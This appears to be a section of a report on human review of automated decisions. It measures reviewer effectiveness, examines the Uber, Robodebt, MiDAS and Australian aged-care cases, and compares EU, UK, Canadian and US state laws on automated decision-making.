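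Another option is to keep the person's judgement separate from the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent judgements instead of showing a person the AI's answer and asking her to improve on it. At a car park, a clerk could read the plate from the photograph before seeing the software's reading, and the system could refer any disagreement to a colleague. This takes longer than pressing a button, but the clerk cannot copy the software's mistake. The check would not catch a cloned plate, because the clerk and the software would both read it correctly.

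### What the regulator found in recruitment

The ICO's recruitment work found that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions. It also shows that human checks can become cursory in practice. The employers who volunteered for the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* used software to score applicants on written answers, tests, games and interviews. They generally required hiring managers to look at the scores and choose candidates themselves.

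The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. In its case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review them all, but he prioritises the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though he clicks the button.

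This kind of review can catch only one type of mistake. If the software overrates a candidate, the manager will probably notice when he reads her answers or meets her. But if it underrates her, he rejects her without reading her answers, and neither he nor the employer is likely to find out. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence.

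Managers can save a lot of time by skipping applicants with low scores. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending three minutes on each would take one person 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. Employers buy the software to avoid that work. The ICO found that the conflict between efficiency and real human involvement was most noticeable in rejections.

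The ICO did not audit these employers or examine outcomes, so nobody knows how many good candidates they lost. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites more reassuring government research, in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. That research covered many uses of AI besides decisions about people, and it relied on what organisations said about their own checks.

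### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Because many of the employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had not set up the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. Ben Green, who ran the risk score experiments with Chen, had warned of a similar problem in government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he notes that many policies let governments use an algorithm if a person oversees or controls the final decision. Legislators assume, without having examined the question closely, that this person will prevent harm. If that assumption is wrong, the policy permits a flawed algorithm and reduces scrutiny of it.

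Suppose a council wants to use unreliable software to detect overstays, and residents object. The council replies that a clerk will approve every charge. That may end the argument, even though nobody has tested whether the clerk catches any mistakes. When a wrongful charge goes out, the council can blame the clerk.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of Green's diagnosis but put more faith in better support for reviewers. They want developers to build in pauses at important points and help users keep track of what the system is doing. They also want organisations to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them practice to keep up their skills. Their position paper does not test whether these measures together would make oversight reliable.

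Supporters of oversight rules can also point out that some reviewers improve decisions and that UK law does not accept a token check as meaningful, but neither point fully answers Green's argument. The default judgment study tested one tool on one task, and a council cannot assume that its own clerk will do as well. The employers the ICO examined thought they had met the legal standard, but on the evidence the regulator saw, many had not.

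Whether the rule helps depends largely on what an organisation would do without it. If the council would have used the software anyway, even a weak check may prevent a few wrongful charges. If it would otherwise have had to improve the software or abandon it, the rule has made things worse. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow it. The council would then have to measure how well its clerk performs.

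### How to measure a reviewer

The override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes, is the easiest figure to collect, but readers can learn very little from it alone. The table shows three invented car parks, each with 1,000 cars and an attendant who overrules the software ten times.

| Car park | Software's mistakes | Overrides | Mistakes caught | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
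| Good software, careful attendant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive attendant | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Good software, attendant who overrules the wrong cars | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The override rate is 1% at all three. A low rate can mean the software is rarely wrong or the attendant rarely looks. The same problem affects agreement rates, which *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used to measure automation bias in a study of parole decisions. Agreement is a fault only when the AI is wrong, so interpreting the rate requires knowing the correct answers. The study also reported its participants' accuracy.

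*Beyond AI advice* uses a more informative method. Where possible, it records people's own answers before they see the AI's and looks only at the cases where the two disagree. It then calculates separately how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. An ideal reviewer would always switch in the first case and never in the second. An operator could do this with a sample of photographs if somebody established the true registration of each car.

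An operator can test a reviewer during her normal work by seeding her queue with known mistakes and counting how many she catches. For a parking clerk, these could include misread plates, cloned plates and cases of double dipping. The operator also needs to include cases it knows are correct, or a clerk who rejects everything will get a perfect score. It must also make sure no seeded charge reaches a driver.

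A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the clerk catches nine of ten seeded errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 98%. If she catches 45 of 50, the range narrows to about 79% to 96%. But adding many errors to the queue may change how she works, as the galaxy experiment in the previous section suggests. A clerk who sees a mistake every 20 cases may be more alert than one who sees a mistake every 500, so the test could overstate her catch rate in normal work.

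The time spent on each case can show that a reviewer did not check it. If it takes at least 15 seconds to open both photographs and compare them with the record, a clerk who approves a charge in three seconds has not checked it. A long time is weaker evidence, since the clerk may have left the case open while doing something else. A fall in the average time is not necessarily a bad sign, because the people reviewing default judgments became both faster and more accurate with help.

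Recording what a reviewer opens is often more useful than timing the review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial summaries, some of which contained one wrong figure planted as a test. It measured effort by counting how many lines of the original accounts the reviewer looked up. Nine look-ups were enough to check every line. The experiment does not show how people behave, but an employer could keep the same kind of count for its hiring managers. If a manager opened the answers of 95% of candidates marked green and 4% of those marked red, the employer would know which rejections nobody had reviewed.

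## How have unreviewed decisions gone wrong?

Unreviewed decisions have done the most damage when software applied a faulty rule to thousands of people before anyone with the power to stop it acted. The governments of Australia and Michigan accused people of owing money partly because their software, Robodebt and MiDAS, spread earnings over weeks in which those people had earned nothing. Uber's software switched off drivers' accounts without a human check. In Australian aged care, a trained assessor meets each applicant but cannot change the funding level the software sets.

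### Uber's driver deactivations

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. It suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them, according to a Reuters report that CNA published. Low ratings could also lead to a suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation.

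The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found that nobody at Uber had taken part in these decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by France's data protection authority, CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers whose accounts were turned off could not take rides, so they immediately lost their income from Uber.

The number of drivers affected is unclear. The case began with 171 French drivers, but PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the AP has not published a total. Uber says the number was small, and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of about five years and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The published findings also do not show how many suspensions were mistaken, and some of the drivers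 may well have been cheating.

Drivers exposed the practice. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, helped organise protests against the company and then lost his account without explanation, according to Swissinfo's *Uber-Fahrer*. He suspected that an algorithm had made the decision and went to the French regulator. He also met Paul-Olivier Dehaye, whose Geneva association PersonalData.IO helps platform workers obtain the data companies hold on them. Dehaye pressed Uber for months and says its answers were often incomplete. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a collective complaint. The case passed to the Dutch data protection authority (AP) because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

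In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000, about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover in 2025. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, and had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. The summary adds that Uber has now stopped the violations.

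Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes part of the finding. Reuters reports that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through software alone, which would imply that it once did. Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board said on 8 October that there was no final court decision, and a 4 November note by the law firm Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), mentions the appeal but no outcome. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers.

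### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly received too much. Its software compared the income people had declared each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the software divided the annual figure into equal fortnightly amounts and calculated the benefit as if the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

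Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (these rates are invented). Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly declares no earnings.

| | Using Mia's real income | Using her average income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
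| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit she received | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$400 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

Both columns use the same correct annual income of A$26,000. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or keeps changing. Averaging can also understate a real debt. If Mia had secretly earned all A$26,000 during her 13 fortnights on benefit, she would owe all A$7,800 she had received, but averaging would still give a debt of A$5,200.

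Before Robodebt, government staff looked into mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, the people accused of owing money had to do that work themselves. Bill Shorten, who became government services minister after the scheme ended, said Robodebt had automated the whole cycle from data-matching to the debt notice, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*. Without staff checks, the government could also pursue far more people. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, by widely reported figures.

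When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in the Federal Court in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

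Recipients were complaining publicly by the end of 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish rulings of that kind, so few other recipients could learn of them. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, a recipient supported by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful.

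The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned about the legality of averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and estimated that running and undoing it cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved. The government repaid what it had collected, paid another A$112 million in the 2021 settlement and agreed in 2025 to pay A$475 million more. The commission also called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*.

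### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. It also averaged each claimant's income over a three-month quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Her pay averages $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $500 in every week of her claim.

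The software then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not answer within ten days, or if the software rated her answers unsatisfactory, it could find her guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended.

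A finding of fraud could bring a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment. If the woman had received $300 a week for eight weeks, the agency could demand the $2,400 back and add a penalty of $9,600, for a total of $12,000 before interest. It could then take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

A review of more than 22,000 of these automated findings found no fraud in 93% of them, according to the federal appeals court's 2019 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a case that claimants brought over the system. Some claimants in that 93% may still have owed money because they had been overpaid by honest mistake. Robert Charette's 2018 article on the system in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* gives the results of a later, larger review by the state.

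| | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

Lawyers for claimants noticed the pattern when clients kept arriving with similar stories. A group of claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone later that year. In 2016 Michigan's auditor general criticised the agency's handling of claimants. The agency reversed the wrongful findings and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed claimants to seek damages for the breach of their constitutional rights, and the state settled that case for $20 million.

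### Australia's aged-care assessments

In November 2025, six years after Robodebt ended, Australia began using the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to set older people's funding for care at home. An assessor interviews each applicant and records their physical, cognitive and social needs in the tool. A rules-based algorithm then uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A second algorithm helps determine how long the applicant waits, according to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile*.

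Assessors are not allowed to replace the result for eligibility, funding or priority, even if they think it is clinically wrong. They still help prepare the applicant's support plan and approve some services, within the limits the result sets. The government wanted consistent results, so it went against expert advice and removed an earlier power to override the algorithm. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) lists the funding level for ongoing home support as an automated decision.

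Decisions made with the IAT are hard to classify as either fully automated or human-approved. A human has assessed the applicant, but nobody with the power to change the funding level has assessed whether it suits her. In Baum and Laux's terms, the assessor is constitutive because the software cannot produce a result without the assessor's answers. The assessor's role would still fail the British regulator's test of meaningful involvement, which requires the authority to alter the decision. A car park attendant would be in the same position if she could correct a misread letter on a number plate but could not raise the barrier for a car that was not on the list.

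The home support system has about 1.1 million users, but nobody has established how many older people received the wrong level. Being placed one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026. In July, Aged Care Guide reported the outcomes of 541 requests. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on, but as with parking appeals, this is not an error rate.

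It is also hard to tell whether the algorithm caused delays. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, described a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months for support. But ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, the month before the tool came into use.

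Complaints from families and assessors exposed the problem within months. Lynda Henderson, who had helped to design the tool, spoke of her "fury" that it had been turned into a prescriptive algorithm. Officials told a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The government had published information about trials and consultations, but the Ombudsman found that these were for earlier versions, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

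The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he found the department had run the system unreasonably and "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of its own legal framework. He recommended changing the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. His investigation showed that the department could not justify its confidence in the algorithm. It did not test whether the results were clinically right, so it does not establish how often the algorithm is wrong.

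The government has so far offered changes to the process around the algorithm. In June the health minister announced a three-month review that did not cover human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). The department also began to allow corrections to errors in the assessment itself, which helps if an assessor recorded a wrong answer but not if the algorithm gives too little weight to a right one. In July the government said that assessors could refer mistaken results to the department, but Anderson doubted this would be enough. The government also put the Attorney-General in charge of developing rules for automated decisions across federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

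In October, the department published some of the tool's calculation rules and the government announced a stronger form of review. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) says a review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. A separate independent review is due in the first half of that year.

The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *APA welcomes Senate commitment to end automated decision-making in aged care* reports that opposition senator Anne Ruston has introduced a bill to let assessors override the algorithm again, and that the Senate has backed a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that at the end of November a Senate committee was still calling for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides.

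### How one fault reaches thousands of people

When software applies a rule wrongly, it repeats the mistake in every case of that kind, while a clerk who misunderstands the rule makes mistakes only in the cases she handles. Robodebt's averaging was wrong for almost anyone whose earnings had changed during the year, and the software could send thousands of them letters in a single week.

Software also removes the disagreement that might have revealed the fault. If nine out of ten clerks had calculated that Mia owed A$5,200, the tenth might have pointed out that she had earned all her wages before her claim, but a program run ten times gives the same answer each time. The Australian government valued this consistency in the aged-care tool, but a consistent tool can give too little to everyone with a particular illness.

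Robodebt and MiDAS made accused people supply the missing evidence, then counted their failure to do so against them. This can produce a very high error rate even if everybody who replies gets the right answer. Suppose software sends letters to 1,000 people, of whom only 100 owe money. If 40% of the other 900 never reply, the software records 360 false debts alongside the 100 real ones, and 78% of its findings are wrong. If better letters halve the number who don't reply, it records 180 false debts, and 64% of its findings are wrong. The evidence against those who still don't reply is as weak as before.

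Replying to a Robodebt notice could mean finding payslips from several years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. The government could get these records more easily because it could require employers to produce them. Drivers who dispute a parking charge face a similar problem on a smaller scale.

People also pay debts they do not owe, because they trust the government's calculations or cannot face disputing them. An agency that counts money recovered will record those payments as successes. The 381,000 people who paid Robodebt demands made the scheme look productive for years, and the government later had to return the money.

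The table compares what people in each case knew, what they had to show and what they could lose before anyone reviewed the decision.

| Case | Notice | What the person had to show | Loss before any review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | No warning before the account stopped working | That there was an innocent explanation for the flag or the ratings | All income from Uber |
| Robodebt | A letter, often years after the payments | What she had earned in each fortnight | Tax refunds or part of a current benefit |
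| MiDAS | A questionnaire, often in an unused online account | That she had not lied | Wages and tax refunds |
| Aged care | A funding level, often without the reasoning behind it | That the level did not meet her needs | Months of care |

As with a frozen bank account, a successful appeal cannot undo the harm. An older woman who waits six months for the right level of care cannot get back the care she missed, and may have gone into hospital or a nursing home in the meantime.

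In each case, the people who could see the harm could not change the software. Claimants' lawyers saw repeated wrongful findings, and aged-care assessors saw results that did not match the person they had just met, but the agencies saw only totals. Anderson criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults, although complaints were its main sign that something was wrong.

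### Would a reviewer have stopped it?

In the Uber case, a reviewer could have prevented some mistaken suspensions for fraud. A detour looks suspicious in a log of distances, but a person who opened a map might see that the main road had been closed. But if Uber's policy was to remove anyone whose rating fell below a certain score, a reviewer who only confirmed the score would have approved nearly every removal. To change the outcome, she would have had to read the complaints behind the ratings and be free to keep a driver on. The AP found fault with the lack of human involvement, not with removing drivers for fraud or poor service. A real review would therefore have answered that part of the legal objection even if most of the drivers had still lost their accounts.

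MiDAS is the clearest case for a human check. An employee who opened the file of the woman with five weeks' wages could have seen that she stopped work before she claimed, and that nobody had read the questionnaire. Findings with some human involvement were wrong 44% of the time, against 85% for those the software made alone. This is consistent with human checks reducing errors, but it is not a fair test because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. Staff began with the software's suspicion and worked under the same rules about missing answers, and they evidently failed to stop thousands of false accusations.

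With Robodebt, the rule itself was unlawful, so a reviewer who checked only that the software had divided by 26 correctly would have approved Mia's debt. To stop it, she would have had to insist on payslips and so reject the method on which the whole scheme depended. After early complaints, the department gave recipients more help from staff but kept using averaging until 2019. Adding reviewers under the same instructions would mainly have slowed the scheme down.

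A qualified person is already present when the aged-care tool is used, so restoring the override would add little time to most cases. It would help applicants whose illnesses the scoring handles badly, if their assessors recognise the problem. It would also make results depend more on the assessor, and Anderson found that the department had not verified whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. An override would not show whether the algorithm generally sets funding too low. To find that out, the department would have to compare funding levels with the care people turn out to need, and there is no public evidence that it has done so.

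Even a reviewer who finds the fault may be able to correct only the case in front of her. In 2017, Carney identified what was wrong with Robodebt, and he had the independence, the legal knowledge and the power to set aside a debt. His rulings cleared the people who had appealed, but the software kept sending the same demand to others for more than two years.

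## What does the law let software decide alone?

Data protection laws generally let software decide minor matters alone, but they differ on serious ones. The EU forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects unless one of three exceptions applies. The UK has allowed most of them since February 2026, provided the person affected can challenge the result. Canada's federal government requires a human to make the final decision when a system's likely impact is high. A car park barrier that applies an allowlist can usually work alone in both the EU and the UK, but an automatic parking charge is much harder to classify as minor or serious.

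### A ban with three exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if software makes a decision about a person, no human is meaningfully involved, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Even when Article 22 does not apply, the GDPR's general duties of accuracy, fairness and openness do. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour.

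An organisation may make such a decision by software alone in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, the organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

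The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. An online lender that receives thousands of applications an hour can argue that it could not offer instant loans without automated decisions. A landlord with three applicants would struggle to make the same argument, because he could read the applications himself.

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" these decisions. Europe's data protection authorities interpreted this in 2017 as a prohibition, not as permission for an organisation to go ahead until somebody objects, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed. An organisation can therefore break the rule even if nobody complains, which matters most for people who don't know that software decided their case. Uber broke this prohibition when its software suspended drivers.

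### Credit scores and explanations

The Court of Justice extended the ban to some companies that only supply a score. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers chose whether to lend.

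The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. The lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen, and the agency would not have to explain it either if calculating the score did not count as a decision.

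The ruling sets no percentage for how "strongly" a bank must rely on a credit score before Article 22 covers the score. A bank that rejects everyone below a cut-off clearly relies on it strongly enough. It is less clear whether a bank does if it gives the score a third of the weight and an employee also considers the applicant's savings and job. A credit agency may therefore not know whether Article 22 covers its score until it knows how each customer uses it.

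*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, dealt with what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her as a poor risk. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court ruled that she should receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave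 a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

The small sum is relevant to car parks. The Court was asked about explanations, so it did not rule that refusing a €10 contract is always a significant decision. But the right it was interpreting belongs to people subject to Article 22 decisions, and it answered on the assumption that the woman refused the contract was one of them. A company would be unwise to treat a refusal as trivial just because little money is involved.

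### Will the EU relax the ban?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new version would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a description of when they are allowed. It would also have let an organisation use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

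The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have accepted only part of this. Its first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May described Article 22 as a right again, but its explanatory text kept the wider contract exception. It added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. Under this draft, having time to read the forms would not by itself prevent the landlord with three applicants from relying on the exception, but he would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract.

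None of this is law yet, so organisations still have to follow the existing Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. EU leaders had asked in March for a deal before the end of the year.

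### Permission with safeguards

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The regulator, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The new rules are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), so the old ones still govern a decision made in January 2026.

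Article 22A defines a significant decision and the test of meaningful human involvement. Article 22C requires an organisation that makes a significant decision by software alone to tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards can all come after the decision has taken effect. A bank may therefore freeze an account at once, without arguing that the freeze was necessary for a contract, as long as it provides the safeguards and has an ordinary legal ground for using the customer's data.

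Article 22B keeps something close to the old ban for sensitive data. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, the organisation needs one of the following:

- the person's explicit consent;
- a contract for which the decision is necessary, together with a substantial public interest;
- a law that requires or authorises the decision, again with a substantial public interest.

A shop door might use software to compare customers' faces with a list of suspected thieves and keep out anyone who matches. Data that identifies people by their faces is sensitive, and a suspected thief is unlikely to consent to its use. If keeping someone out counts as a significant decision, as it might at the only pharmacy in town, the shop could not easily leave that decision to software in the UK or the EU.

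An organisation also cannot base these decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime, that Parliament has approved in advance. It may rely on an ordinary legitimate interest, but according to the ICO, the organisation must then assess the effect on people's rights and interests. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, so the scope of these rules could change without a new Act.

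The guidance is also still unsettled, because the regulator missed its target of publishing a final version in the summer of 2026. The older guidance remains available until the final version appears, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, probably in 2027. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, courts will probably have to take the code into account, which would give it more force than ordinary guidance.

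The EU approach gives more protection to people who never complain, because the organisation has to justify automation before it starts. The UK approach lets an organisation automate useful decisions that fit none of the three exceptions, but relies on the affected person to notice a mistake and challenge it. How well it protects people therefore depends on whether appeals work, which the next section covers.

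### Grading systems by their impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds federal government departments, not private companies. It covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The assessment places the system at one of four levels:

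| Level | Typical effect of its decisions | Who may make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A human |

A department that used an allowlist at its staff car park would presumably be at level I. A tool like Australia's aged-care algorithm, which sets someone's funding for months or years, looks more like level III, so in Canada an official would have had to make the final decision.

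This is easier to apply than a test of "similarly significant" effects, because the department settles the question once for the whole system. But the level then stays the same even for someone in an unusual situation, such as a doctor who meets a level I barrier on her way to an emergency.

The scoring also lets safeguards such as consultation and data checks remove the need for a human to make the final decision. This is a weakness because safeguards may well make a system better, but they do not make a wrong decision easier to reverse. Systems score from 0% to 100% for impact, and level III starts above 50%. If the department earns at least 80% of the available marks for its safeguards, the assessment takes 15% off the impact score. A system that scores 55% therefore drops to about 47%, which is level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

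### Two American states

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses already using it for significant decisions. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026) lists the areas covered as employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare. The list makes the rules more predictable than Europe's open-ended test. Parking is not on it, so the rules probably don't cover a parking barrier in California, however much a refusal matters to the driver.

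The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by using a reviewer who understands the output, considers the other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Otherwise it generally has to give notice and offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or a qualifying appeal to a human. In effect, many businesses can choose whether to involve a person before or after the decision.

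A separate California bill, SB 947, would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems for significant decisions, according to a summary of an article by Tonsager, Rashby and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling. State lawmakers were still considering the bill in August 2026. Its provisions on discipline and dismissal would apply from 1 July 2027. A delivery company could then use software to flag a driver for dismissal, but could not let the software dismiss him and leave human review to an appeal.

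Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, so a company cannot avoid the law by adding a clerk who usually follows the software. Legal 500 reports that a company has 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person affected can ask for some of their data, correct mistakes, and request meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase could leave people without a review in small cases, where each review costs more than the decision is worth to the company.

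A federal court order limits how soon Colorado can enforce the law. The US Department of Justice had joined a lawsuit against the state's earlier AI act, and on 27 April the parties agreed to an order that also covers its replacement. The order bars the state's attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to suspend the law. The challenger must make that request within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final regulations. The state had scheduled a public hearing on those regulations for 26 October.

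Suppose Colorado adopts the regulations on 15 December. The request is then due by 12 January. If the court rules on 1 March, the attorney general can never act on violations committed up to 15 March. The law remains valid, so companies still have to comply from 1 January.

### Oversight without approval

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Many systems used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits count as high-risk.

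The AI Act does not require a person to approve each output, except for some uses of remote biometric identification. A system that acts without waiting for approval but lets a person intervene could satisfy Article 14 of the Act. If its decisions were significant and the person did not assess each one, they could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. The two rules apply separately, so a company that complies with the AI Act cannot assume that it complies with the GDPR.

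The oversight duty does not apply yet. On 29 June 2026 the Council adopted an amendment postponing it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. For AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028. The duty probably won't affect most car parks, because a plain allowlist is unlikely to count as AI. Plate-reading software may well count, but reading plates at a barrier is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

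### Australia's piecemeal permissions

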